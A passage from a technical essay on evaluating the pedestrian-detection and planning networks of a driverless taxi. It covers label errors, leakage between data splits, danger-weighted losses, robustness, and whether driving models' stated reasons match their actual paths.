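The problem is worse for the taxi, because its emergency brake also relies on lidar. If all the labels come from the lidar, every labelled pedestrian is one that the lidar has detected, so the brake will appear to catch 100% of the camera network's misses. People whom both sensors miss do not appear in the test. Lidar labels can be useful for training the camera network, but the company needs a separate source of labels to measure how often the two layers fail together.

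Most large labelling operations now also use neural networks to label data. These can be much bigger than the network in the car because they don't have to run in real time, and they can use later frames to interpret earlier ones. They work better for some tasks than for others. In the driving dataset KITScenes, networks made the first labels for traffic signs and people verified them, but people drew the map's lanes themselves. *Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets* describes reliable automatic labelling of maps as an open problem.

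Reviewers of automatic labels should preferably start from too many boxes, because deleting a wrong box is much easier than noticing a missing one. *IndoorCrowd* (2026) tested three automatic methods for labelling people in indoor scenes. One method, SAM3, found 88% to 98% of the people, depending on the scene. In the most crowded scene, it produced 3,596 predictions for 2,128 people, and only 52% of the predictions were correct. A reviewer would have to delete over 1,700 boxes but would have relatively few people left to find. The other two methods made fewer false predictions but missed more people, which makes them a poorer starting point for safety work.

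Reviewers also have to avoid accepting a label just because the machine suggested it. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, compared answers from people who saw a suggested class with answers from people who did not. The suggestion raised the share of votes for that class by about 17 percentage points for kitchen objects, but had no such effect for the road users in KITTI, perhaps because people rarely confuse a car with a pedestrian. The bias may well return for the taxi's hard cases, such as a dark shape under an umbrella.

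Imperfect automatic labels can still be good enough for training. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) reports an experiment in which automatic labels reached a mean average precision of 63.9% against human labels and missed cyclists most often. Four detectors already trained for use on cars were then trained on these labels, and all four became more accurate than the labels. This is possible when errors are irregular, because the network learns the pattern that most of the labels share. Training would not correct the errors for a kind of person whom the automatic labeller nearly always misses. The result also does not justify using such labels in a test, where a cyclist missing from the labels would not be counted.

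### How missing labels distort a test

Suppose the taxi's test images show 10,000 pedestrians and the network misses 100 of them, or 1%. The labellers have omitted 300 pedestrians, including 60 of those 100. The test can count only the 9,700 labelled people, of whom the network misses 40:

measured miss rate = 40 ÷ 9,700 ≈ 0.41%

The true rate is more than twice as high. The numbers are illustrative, but the example shows that which people the labellers omit matters more than how many. If they had omitted 300 people at random, about three would have been among the network's 100 misses, and the test would have given 97 ÷ 9,700, or 1%.

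An overlap like this is quite plausible, because people who are far away, in the dark or half hidden are difficult for both labellers and networks. Omissions in the training data make the overlap larger. The loss treats a person without a box as background, so the network can lower it by ignoring people like her. The test will not reveal this if its labellers worked in the same way.

Missing labels also create apparent false alarms. The network correctly detects 240 of the 300 unlabelled pedestrians, but the test counts each detection as an error. If an engineer tunes the network to avoid these apparent errors, it will miss more real people.

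Superfluous labels have the opposite effect. If the network misses 10 of 100,000 pedestrians, it meets a limit of one in 10,000. But if the labellers have also marked 100 people on posters, and the network rightly ignores them, the test records 110 misses and the network appears to exceed the limit by a factor of 11. With limits this strict, the company has to look at the image behind every recorded miss. It can then correct the superfluous labels, but this review does not cover misses that the test did not record.

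### Finding the errors

*Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) showed the risk of treating the labels of public driving datasets as the truth, as researchers had done for a long time. Kang and colleagues searched 46 scenes from a dataset that Lyft had published, with labels from a leading commercial supplier, and found errors in 32. The errors included unlabelled vehicles, some of which were moving and within 20 metres of the car.

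Their program, Fixy, uses existing labels to learn which sizes and speeds are common for each kind of object. It then looks for objects that a detection network follows over several frames but that no person has labelled. If a supposed truck keeps a plausible volume and moves at a plausible speed, it is probably real, so the program puts it near the top of a list for human reviewers. A box that changes size from frame to frame goes to the bottom. In a 15-second scene that had failed an internal check, Kang and colleagues counted 24 objects without labels. Fixy found 18 of them, including a motorcycle that was visible for less than a second and that the first internal check had also missed. They believe this scene is typical of their data, but a scene that has failed a check is weak evidence for that.

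Penquitt and colleagues relabelled the pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images, which originally had 896 pedestrian labels, and estimated in 2025 that at least 18% of pedestrian labels were missing or badly placed. This figure excludes very small people, doubtful cases and most of the people in "don't care" regions. The original labellers had overlooked 42 clearly recognisable pedestrians who were at least 40 pixels tall and outside those regions. The taxi's network would have to detect people of this size.

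Estimates for all kinds of object are much higher. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) reports a check of 97 KITTI images that added 430 boxes to the original 566. Almost all the additions were cars, mostly distant or partly hidden. Penquitt and colleagues (2026) increased the number of labelled objects in KITTI by 60%, from 39,597 to 63,348, but in Cityscapes, another driving dataset, by only 5%. KITTI's original rules allowed labellers to leave out many of the added objects, so not all of the omissions were errors. When the researchers counted only clear cases at least 40 pixels tall, the missing objects came to 2.4% of the original labels in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes.

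The choice of labels had a large effect on test scores. These are the average precision scores of four detectors on the old and new KITTI labels, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Detector | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| Grounding DINO | 29.2 | 39.4 |

The top three detectors had trained on KITTI's own labels and had apparently learned to leave out what its labellers left out. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, had not trained on those labels, and it moved from last place in this table to first with the new ones. A company choosing a detector would therefore have made a different choice with the new labels than with the originals. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that rankings remain largely stable across their four datasets, but KITTI is a clear exception.

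#### Automatic checks and their blind spot

Programs for finding label errors still miss many of them, up to 66% in the 2025 experiment. The 2026 study compared three specialised methods with a simple rule, which takes all detections without a matching label and sorts them by the detector's confidence. The simple rule did best on every dataset. On KITTI, it found 62% of the errors, and 57% of its suggestions were correct. On Cityscapes, the figures were 44% and 28%. Such methods looked better in earlier tests because researchers had inserted artificial errors, which seem easier to find than real ones.

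These programs compare the labels with the output of a detector, so they cannot find a person whom both the labels and the detector have missed. If the taxi company checks its labels with the network it is testing, it can recover at most the 240 omitted pedestrians whom the network detects. The test would then have 9,940 labelled people and still only 40 recorded misses, which gives a miss rate of 0.40%. This estimate is slightly further from the true rate than the estimate from the original labels, even though the labels have improved considerably.

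To find the other 60, the company needs a source that doesn't miss the same people. Later frames help because a shape that nobody can identify at 40 metres is often clearly a child at 15, and the labeller can then trace her back through the recording. Lidar helps find people in dark clothes.

A second labeller who starts from the unlabelled images also helps, but only partly, because both labellers tend to overlook the same difficult pedestrians. If the images contain 10,000 pedestrians and each labeller finds 9,700, with 9,500 in common, together they find 9,900 and miss 100. A standard estimate of the total is 9,700 × 9,700 ÷ 9,500, or about 9,904, which implies that they missed only about four. The estimate is too low because it assumes that the labellers overlook people independently.

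Penquitt and colleagues warn that poor corrections can add more errors than they remove. The cheapest method they tried, in which people answered only "Is this a pedestrian?", introduced several hundred new errors. When experts searched samples of the images again, they found that even the careful 2026 labels lacked 3.8% of the objects in Cityscapes and 11.6% in KITTI. Most of the missing objects are probably small, but the taxi's limit is one miss in 10,000. The company can hardly label every distant figure to that standard, so it should focus most of its effort on people close enough that the taxi may have to brake for them.

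### Leakage from neighbouring frames

Once the images are well labelled, the company divides them into three sets. It fits the network's parameters to the training set, uses a development set to choose between versions, and keeps the test set for the final measurement. Assigning images to these sets at random works badly for driving data, because neighbouring frames are recorded a fraction of a second apart. If 70% of the frames go into training and 30% into testing, the chance that both neighbours of a test frame are also test frames is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. The other 91% of test frames have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set.

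*Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (Babu, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with ten people who develop perception software at a carmaker. All six who worked on data or networks had encountered leakage, and most blamed the way they had split the data. One had pooled images from several vehicles and divided them at random. The interviewees said they had noticed the problem long before production, sometimes because a score looked implausibly good. This is only partly reassuring, because they could not report leakage they had missed.

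In an earlier experiment, reported in *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2024) caused leakage on purpose. They used Cirrus, a dataset of seven separate drives, with five for training and two for testing. Their detector scored 0.486 at first. They then replaced some training images with copies of test images and retrained it. The score rose to 0.595 with 10% of the test images in the training set, and to 0.835 with all of them. These higher scores give no reason to think the detector would make driving safer.

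The same team looked for near-copies using a perceptual hash, a short code that changes little when someone resizes an image or alters its colours, so images with similar codes usually look alike. Between the Cirrus training and test sets, the program found 47 pairs whose codes differed by no more than its threshold. In KITTI it found more than 27,000, although KITTI had only about one and a half times as many possible pairs.

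Babu and colleagues split the KITTI data themselves, using the first 5,231 labelled images for training and the other 2,250 for testing. This put two almost identical images, numbers 1453 and 5442, on opposite sides of the split, so the numbering evidently does not keep drives together. Splitting a numbered list in two therefore does not keep near-copies of training images out of the test set. Their conclusion that studies using KITTI share a systematic error goes too far, because other researchers may have split the data more carefully.

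A check for similar images is worth running, but it can miss images of the same scene. An engineer in the 2026 interviews described recordings of the same place from opposite directions, which share few pixels. Comparing GPS positions finds these cases. Some teams also compare images with a pretrained network that responds more to content than to exact appearance.

#### What a frame is worth

Neighbouring frames cause trouble even if they all stay in the test set, because they make it look larger than it is. Suppose the test set has 1,000 sequences of 100 frames. If the network misses a woman in one frame, it will probably miss her in the next, so the second frame adds little information. Write m for the number of frames in a sequence, ρ for the correlation between the results of any two of them and σ² for the variance of a single result. The variance of the sum over the sequence is then

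m × σ² + m × (m − 1) × ρ × σ² = m × σ² × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Independent frames would give only m × σ². The expression in square brackets is therefore the factor by which correlation shrinks the value of the data. With N frames in total:

effective sample size = N ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

For 100,000 frames and a correlation of 0.5, this is 100,000 ÷ 50.5, or about 1,980 independent frames. If the network is wrong on 1% of frames, treating all 100,000 as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.94% to 1.06%. The correct interval is roughly 0.56% to 1.44%.

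Recording more frames of the same scenes hardly helps. With 1,000 frames per sequence instead of 100, the test set would be ten times as large but equivalent to only 1,998 independent frames. Doubling the number of sequences would double the equivalent number of independent frames. The formula is a simplification, because frames far apart in time are usually less correlated than neighbouring ones. A long drive past many different people is therefore equivalent to more independent frames than the formula gives.

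### Leakage from repeated places

Keeping each drive in one set prevents leakage between neighbouring frames, but drives in different sets may still cover the same street. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023), by researchers at Chalmers University of Technology and the company Zenseact, examined this problem for networks that draw a map of the road from camera images. The two datasets usually used for this task, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, keep each drive in one set, but in nuScenes 79% of the validation images and 85% of the test images were taken within five metres of a training image. In Argoverse 2, the shares were 45% and 42%.

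The researchers then divided both datasets by place and trained the networks again. They also tried a harder division, in which the training and evaluation images came from different cities. These are the scores of one of the best networks, MapTRv2, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Division | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| Different places in the same cities | 26.2 | 55.2 |
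| Different cities | 21.4 | 45.5 |

On nuScenes, the network's score fell by almost two thirds when it had to map unfamiliar streets. With the original division of the data, another network drew a side road that was not visible in any of its camera images, presumably because it recognised the place and reproduced the map from training. The score fell less on Argoverse 2, perhaps partly because that dataset covers 17 square kilometres in six cities, while nuScenes covers about five in two.

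The study also supports the argument about correlated frames. The researchers trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives. The score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original division but by at most 0.7 on the division by place, because the extra frames had mostly helped the network to memorise streets.

The effect on pedestrian detection is probably smaller, because most of the pedestrians will have changed between two visits, whereas the road keeps its shape and the network can reuse what it learned. The researchers acknowledge that dividing the data by drive was reasonable for detecting moving objects. Still, a network can learn that a certain statue is not a person or that people wait at a certain tram stop, and some of the same commuters will be there every morning.

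### Choosing a split

| Split by | Prevents | Does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Single frames, at random | Exact duplicates, if someone removes them first | Neighbouring frames in both sets |
| Whole sequences | Neighbouring frames in both sets | The same streets and regular pedestrians in both sets |
| Place | Memory of particular streets | The same weather and season in both sets |
| Time | Data from the future in training | The same streets in both sets |

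Abbaspour and colleagues give a good example of lost independence: consecutive video frames end up in different sets. They also recommend random sampling that keeps conditions in proportion, but they don't say that it must draw whole sequences. Sampling single frames this way would cause the fault they warn about.

The choice between the better splits depends on what the company wants to know. The taxi will drive on streets where the company has already recorded data, so a test on the same streets at a later date resembles its service quite closely. Some familiarity with the surroundings is an advantage the taxi will also have in service. The result would be far too optimistic for a new district, so the company should estimate performance there by testing on places that are not in the training data. Abrecht and colleagues mention Cityscapes as an example, because it assigns each city to only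 one of its sets.

A strict test would use both new places and later dates, but it uses up a lot of data. If the company reserves a fifth of the districts and the last fifth of the recording period, and the data are spread evenly, 64% of the data remain for training and 4% for this test. The other 32% come from either a reserved district or the reserved period, but not both, so they fit neither set. The company can use part of them for separate tests of a new place and a new season. It also has to check that the reserved districts include enough children, trams and unlit corners for the test to be useful.

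### Wearing out a test set

Even a perfectly separate test set loses its independence when developers use it repeatedly. Suppose they try 20 versions of the network, all with a true error rate of 1%, on the test set that is worth 1,980 independent frames. The measured rates will vary by chance, and if they vary independently, the lowest will be about 0.6%. In practice, the versions will resemble each other and the effect will be smaller, but the company will still tend to choose a version whose measured error rate is too low by chance, and then report that rate.

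The usual remedy is to withhold the test set from the developers. A separate team keeps the images and labels, runs the network and returns only the result. This prevents anyone from training on the test images by accident, but the developers still learn a little about the test set from each result. Abrecht and colleagues point to machine learning competitions, where entrants repeatedly submit entries for scoring on a hidden test set. They cite research showing that repeated submissions could make the measured performance unreliable, though they did not necessarily lead to the choice of a worse network.

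The taxi company can limit the damage by using the development set for everyday comparisons and recording every use of the withheld set. The rule about failures is the hardest to keep. If the network misses a child in the withheld set, the developers will want to see the image, and they should, for safety. They will then collect similar scenes and train on them, so the whole sequence has to move to the development data and the test team has to record a new one.

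## Designing and training the network

Once the test data are separate, the taxi company can build the network. Its developers choose an architecture, initial parameters, a loss function and a way of drawing examples from the training set, then pick one of the versions they have trained. Each choice can improve one property and worsen another, and tests may not reveal this. Abrecht and colleagues therefore ask developers to justify their choices with evidence about possible side effects. Mirzarazi, Danishvar and Mousavi (2024), in *The Safety Risks of AI-Driven Solutions in Autonomous Road Vehicles*, also recommend recording the architecture, dataset and training settings so that others can reproduce the network and assess it accurately.

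### Architecture, pretraining and sampling

The architecture determines what information reaches the output and how quickly. A child 22 metres away is 45 pixels tall in the taxi's camera image. Halving the image's width and height cuts a typical network's computation to about a quarter, but it also shrinks the child to about 22 pixels. Processing the full-resolution image takes longer, and at 50 km/h the taxi travels 1.4 metres each extra tenth of a second. To justify their choice, the developers should record the missed detections at each distance and the delay on the taxi's own computer for every image size they tried.

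Developers also choose whether to give the network a memory. Sämann and colleagues point out that convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, do not use the continuity of video. Recurrent networks can, because they carry information from one frame to the next. This helps when a pedestrian disappears behind a van for half a second, but it can also carry an error forward, so developers should measure how long errors last.

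Pretraining means starting from parameters already fitted to another, usually larger, dataset. It helps when the company has few images of its own, but the network may inherit biases from data the company has never inspected. The other dataset may also contain some of the company's test images. Developers should therefore record where the parameters came from, what they know about the data behind them, and how the network compares with one trained from scratch.

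Large networks can also train smaller ones. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the driverless taxi company trains "teacher" networks that are too big to run in a car, then transfers their abilities to smaller "students". Because the student learns from the teacher's outputs, this can work without human labels. But the student can also learn the teacher's mistakes, so the company needs to know the teacher's errors as well as the student's.

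Sampling determines how often the network trains on each kind of example. If 100 of the taxi's 100,000 training images show children on rainy nights, and the developers use each of these 20 times as often as the others, their share of the training examples rises from 0.1% to about 2%. However, they are still the same 100 images, and the network may memorise the coats and street corners in them. The developers should test a network trained at this sampling rate on images of other children and check whether it has become worse at detecting everyone else.

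### Weighting the loss by danger

Developers can also leave the sample as it is and give each example a weight w in the loss:

weighted loss = [w₁ × ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + w_N × ℓ(f(x_N), y_N)] ÷ (w₁ + … + w_N)

Suppose the company compares two early versions of its network on 1,000 pedestrians near the taxi and 9,000 distant ones. Both versions still miss pedestrians far more often than the required limit of one miss in 10,000 encounters.

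| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Near pedestrians missed | 10 (1%) | 5 (0.5%) |
| Distant pedestrians missed | 450 (5%) | 720 (8%) |
| All misses, unweighted | 460 | 725 |
| Total if a near miss counts 50 times | 950 | 970 |
| Total if a near miss counts 100 times | 1,450 | 1,220 |

If a near miss counts w times as much as a distant one, the totals are 10w + 450 for A and 5w + 720 for B. They are equal at w = 54, so the company should prefer B only if a near miss counts more than 54 times as much. An expert estimate of 20 to 200 doesn't settle the choice, because that range includes values on both sides of 54. The record should include the chosen weight, the estimate of harm behind it and the point at which the ranking changes.

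The same weight can cause problems in training. With w = 54, the near pedestrians would make up 10% of the examples but 86% of the total weight. The network might then get much worse at detecting distant people, whom the taxi may reach a few seconds later.

#### A loss for endangered pedestrians

To estimate how much danger each pedestrian is in, Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, used a dataset with positions, speeds and maps as well as images. They calculated the earliest time t at which the car and the pedestrian could collide, allowing for every movement the pedestrian might make. Together with the distance d, this gives a danger score κ between 0 and 1:

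κ = ⅔ × (1 − t²/t_max²) + ⅓ × (1 − d²/d_max²)

Each bracket is zero beyond its limit. If the limits were 4 seconds and 40 metres, a pedestrian 20 metres away whom the car could hit in 2 seconds would score 0.75. The distance term is needed because a slow car can travel only a short distance in a few seconds, so time alone would underrate a person right next to it.

The score then enters the focal loss, which many detectors use to reduce the influence of examples they already classify well. If p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, the adapted loss is

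loss = −α × (1 − p)^(γ − κ) × ln(p)

The constants α and γ are 0.25 and 2, and κ = 0 gives the ordinary focal loss.

| Probability p | Loss at κ = 0 | Loss at κ = 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.466 | 0.518 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.087 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.0003 | 0.0026 | 10 |

Lyssenko and colleagues tested two pretrained detectors and report that about four passes through the data with the new loss reduced misses of endangered pedestrians without worsening detection of the others. But as the table shows, the formula increases the loss most, in relative terms, for people the network already recognises. For an endangered child with a probability of 0.1, the loss rises by only 11%, far less than a factor of 54. The slope of the loss, which determines how strongly her example changes the parameters, is about 8% smaller than before. The method probably helps most with people the network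 partly recognises.

#### Losses for prediction and planning

Networks that predict where people will go can use similar weights. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) multiplies the squared error in each coordinate by a fixed factor if the error exceeds a threshold. This discourages large errors whether or not they are dangerous. Predicting that a pedestrian will be a metre too far along the pavement gets the same penalty as predicting that she will be on the kerb when she will be a metre into the road. *STRAP* (2025) predicts vehicle paths and scales the loss by the estimated risk of the situation, which is closer to what safety requires, provided the risk estimate is good.

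End-to-end planners often combine several losses. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an imitation loss, usually the distance from a human driver's path, and a collision loss for plans that hit other road users. *SafeDrive* (2026) adds up six weighted terms. The weights can determine which plan has the lowest total loss. Suppose one plan has an imitation loss of 0.3 and no collision loss, while another has a loss of 0.1 on each. With equal weights, the plan that causes a collision has the lower total, 0.2 compared with 0.3. The safe plan has the lower total only if the collision loss has more than twice the weight of the imitation loss.

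### Equal scores, different failures

The choice between the trained versions remains uncertain even after the weights are fixed, because Network B's advantage is that it missed five fewer nearby pedestrians. If the two networks' 15 misses of nearby pedestrians involve 15 different people, two equally good networks would produce a split at least this uneven about 30% of the time. The difference for distant pedestrians is far too large to be due to chance. Since the case for B depends on the less certain of the two differences, the developers should record this uncertainty together with the selection rule and every version they tried.

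More data of the same kind would reduce the uncertainty but could leave another problem, underspecification. The training data and the loss often do not determine which of several solutions the network learns. Suppose one version of the taxi's network recognises pedestrians mainly by their heads and shoulders, and another mainly by their legs. Both score the same on the development set, where most people are fully visible. The first misses a woman whose umbrella hides her head and shoulders, and the second misses her when a parked car hides her legs.

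Even chance events in training can change how a network performs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) compared image networks that differed only in their random seed, the number used to generate the random choices in training. The networks performed almost identically on ordinary tests but very differently on corrupted images. Large pretrained networks had the same problem.

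In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), differences between runs of the same pretrained network came only from the order and grouping of the training examples, because every run started from the same parameters. In the clearest cases, one of five runs for one network and two of five for another did much worse than the rest on all three sets of unfamiliar images. The task was to judge whether shapes were the same or different, so the size of the effect may not carry over to driving. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), which covers medical images, argues that differences between seeds also mean more evidence is needed to call one type of network better than another.

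The taxi company should approve a particular set of trained parameters rather than a training procedure, because another run on the same data may produce a network with different weaknesses. It can also train five versions with different random seeds and compare them on images where the head or the legs are hidden. If the results differ widely, the developers can add training images that show only the head or only the legs, so that a network relying on the missing cue has a higher loss.

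### Brittleness and flicker

A brittle network changes its output a lot when the input changes in a way that should not matter. Abrecht and colleagues describe a network that classifies a monkey as a person after someone adds a guitar to the image. On the road, the change may be different lighting, a raindrop on the lens or sensor noise.

In video, brittleness appears as flicker. The network detects a pedestrian in one frame, misses her in the next and finds her again in the third. Suppose the taxi's tracking software accepts a pedestrian only after detections in three consecutive frames, and the camera takes ten frames a second. Acceptance takes three frames if the network detects her in every frame, but 14 on average if it detects her in a random half of them. At 50 km/h, the taxi travels 15 metres in the additional 1.1 seconds. Software that accepts a single detection would react sooner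 but brake for more false alarms. The crash in Tempe showed that the tracking rules have to tolerate some flicker.

Moving the camera changes which object a pixel shows, so measurements of flicker need to correct for that movement. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) measured flicker in drone video. For one network, the labels of about 30% of pixels changed between sampled frames before the correction, and 26% changed after it. Car cameras and ordinary frame rates may give quite different numbers, but the correction is just as necessary there.

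A robustness requirement should limit the error rate rather than the drop in accuracy. Abbaspour and colleagues require that moderate camera noise, light to moderate rain or fog, and position errors of up to five metres reduce the accuracy of their ODD detector by less than 1%. If the detector is 99% accurate, a drop of 0.9 percentage points almost doubles its error rate, from 1% to 1.9%. The taxi's pedestrian network is allowed to miss one person in 10,000, and the same drop would raise that to 91.

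#### The price of robustness training

Augmentation is the simplest way to make a network more robust. Adversarial training goes further and searches for the most harmful change to each image:

average loss = average of [the largest ℓ(f(x + δ), y) for any change δ no larger than ε]

The limit ε keeps the changes so small that people hardly notice them. In each training step, the computer first finds the change δ within this limit that raises the loss most, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered image. This protects mainly against the kinds of changes the search covers. A printed patch alters a few pixels a great deal, so developers have to include patches in training separately.

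Abrecht and colleagues warn that adversarial training can make a network worse on ordinary images and less robust to some other disturbances. Suppose the taxi's network misses 1 in 10,000 pedestrians normally and 1,000 in 10,000 when there is a patch, and adversarial training changes these rates to 2 and 100 in 10,000. The retrained network misses fewer people overall only if more than about one encounter in 900 involves a patch, and it no longer meets the limit of one miss in 10,000 on ordinary streets.

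Patches are presumably much rarer than that, but past frequencies are of little use in predicting a deliberate attack, because someone could put a patch at a busy crossing. The taxi company might do better to keep the ordinary network and rely on the lidar brake against patches, since a pattern made to confuse a camera network will not necessarily confuse a lidar. In either case, the developers should record results on both clean and attacked images.

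### What explanations can show

Engineers usually don't know how a network recognises a pedestrian, because training produces the features that the network uses, and these pass through many layers before they affect the output. Knowing this would let engineers predict many of the network's failures. Abrecht and colleagues conclude that, without this knowledge, engineers must rely largely on statistical tests that treat the network as a black box.

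Heatmaps partially explain a network's output by marking the parts of an image that influenced it. One way to make a heatmap is to cover one small area of the image at a time and measure how far the network's confidence falls. Suppose the network's confidence that there is a pedestrian falls from 0.95 to 0.30 when engineers cover her head and shoulders, but only to 0.93 when they cover her legs. The engineers then have good reason to suspect that the network will have trouble detecting pedestrians whose heads and shoulders are hidden by umbrellas. Sämann and colleagues recommend that experts review heatmaps to find such weaknesses, because a network that relies on one part of the body may miss people when something hides that part.

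A heatmap shows where the network is sensitive, but not which property of that area matters. The network may respond to the shape of the shoulders or to their contrast with a bright wall. The grey rectangle that covers the head is also unlike anything on the street, so it may itself cause errors. The engineers therefore have to test their suspicion on images of real people with umbrellas. Even if a hundred heatmaps look reasonable, the next one may not.

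Mathematical proofs about a network's behaviour would be much stronger evidence, but Sämann and colleagues noted in 2020 that the available methods for producing them did not scale to modern networks. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 review, finds that most published work on learned planners reports better benchmark results, while formal verification remains much less developed.

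### Modular and end-to-end systems

In a modular system, engineers decide what information passes from perception to planning, such as a list of objects with their classes, positions and speeds. In a pure end-to-end system, they specify no such interface and train the whole network together. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists fewer components as an advantage of the end-to-end approach and poor interpretability as a major problem.

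A list of objects may omit details that an end-to-end network could use, such as the fact that a pedestrian 18 metres away is looking at her phone. Hand-written planning rules also have limits. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that the company's earlier modular approach had been "so much easier to debug" but that "codifying human values was really difficult".

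#### What disappears with the object list

The taxi company requires the network to detect a pedestrian from at least 22 metres away. A pure end-to-end network has no output that corresponds to a detection, so engineers can observe only whether the taxi brakes. They can still divide the permitted failures between this network and the lidar brake, but not between perception and planning. Testing is also harder, because labelled images are enough to check detections but not braking, which changes what the camera records next.

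Without intermediate outputs, engineers also lose a way to find the causes of failures. If the taxi does not brake for the woman with the umbrella, the network may have failed to recognise her, or it may have recognised her but predicted that she would wait. The first problem calls for more images of umbrellas, and the second for more examples of people stepping into the road. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's modular software recorded a class and a predicted path for the object, which let investigators reconstruct the errors to a tenth of a second and showed what Uber had to change.

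A modular system also lets a company reuse evidence. If its engineers change only the planning software, their tests of the perception network remain valid, although they have to test the whole car again. Joint training can change every module at once. Even so, *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) predicts that the current practice of approving modules one by one will reach its limits in fully autonomous driving. It proposes training modules together while keeping them open to inspection. The modules may also report on their own reliability.

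#### What developers offer instead

Waymo trains its system end to end but keeps some intermediate outputs. Its networks exchange learned numerical codes, which can carry more information than a list of objects. They also produce objects, their attributes and a map of the road. Waymo uses these outputs to check driving decisions, run simulations and give feedback in training. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) rejects pure end-to-end driving as too opaque and describes a separate layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws.

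This restores part of the lost argument. If the system reports a pedestrian and proposes a path through her, the check can reject the path. However, the planner can also use the learned codes, so a correct object list does not prove that a decision was based on it. It is also hard to judge from outside how independent the check is. Waymo calls the layer independent, but in its 2025 description the same part of the model produces both the paths and signals for checking them. If a shared component misses a pedestrian, the path and the check may both fail. Neither account gives the rate of such joint failures, which the taxi company needed for its lidar brake.

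Waymo also has an interest in this debate, because some of its competitors rely on single end-to-end networks. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models still hallucinate. But Alex Kendall, who runs the end-to-end developer Wayve, similarly says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that he does not expect more data alone to remove hallucinations. He wants an end-to-end architecture that is functionally safe and supports a safety case based on the car's behaviour.

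NVIDIA runs two systems in parallel in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. An end-to-end network does most of the driving, while a classical system adds redundancy, safety limits and outputs that engineers can inspect. The CLA is a Level 2 car, so a human driver must still supervise it. A driverless taxi with the same design would need much stronger evidence that the classical system catches the network's errors.

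Researchers have built similar safeguards. *Argus* (2025) monitors an end-to-end driving system and takes over when it detects a hazard. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) shows that even an end-to-end network not designed for modular use can supply obstacle detections and lane estimates to a separate safety layer.

### Networks that state their reasons

Vision-language-action networks produce text as well as a path. A typical output might be "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing", followed by a path on which the car slows down. *Lost in Fog* (2026) explains that this appeals to engineers who have to certify a car under ISO 21448 or ISO/PAS 8800, because they can question and audit a stated reason. The reason could replace some of the information lost with the object list, but only if the path depends on it. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey,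 warns that such a network may give a confident but false justification for a wrong decision.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four of these networks in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They changed the text that a network had produced, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right", measured how far the path moved, and subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. For comparison, they blanked the camera images.

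In two networks, AutoVLA and ORION, changing the meaning of the text moved the path about 3% as much as blanking the cameras did. Deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler moved the path about 16% as much. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 was more sensitive to meaning, at 14% to 19%. A weak response to meaning makes the text a poor explanation of the path, but it is not necessarily dangerous, because a car should ignore a false statement that the road is clear if its cameras show a pedestrian.

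The researchers also compared the models' unedited statements with the resulting paths. Alpamayo-1.5 ended up on the side it had announced in 71 of 155 scenes, about what chance would produce. This count may be too low, because a bend in the road could carry a car to the left even after a small nudge to the right. Still, the typical endpoints after "left" and "right" differed by one centimetre. AutoVLA matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset, even though changing its text had little effect. Its text and path probably agree because both depend on the same inputs. These results matter for NVIDIA's safety argument because its driving software uses an Alpamayo network in the end-to-end half and relies on a separate, safety-certified system for the other half.

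#### Checking paths against stated facts

A more promising design lets engineers trace how the text affects the planned path. Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Steering*, left an end-to-end planner unchanged and had a second network list facts about the scene, such as the colour of the traffic light and the free distance ahead. A program with fixed rules then removed any proposed path that contradicted these facts. Engineers can see which fact caused a path to be removed, even if that fact is wrong.

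On a hard benchmark, the check raised the driving score by 2.4 points. It did 2.0 points better than a control that changed the path in the same frames without using the facts, but that margin could be due to chance. With exact facts from maps and labels, the margin was 3.6 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance, so the quality of the facts seems to matter a lot.

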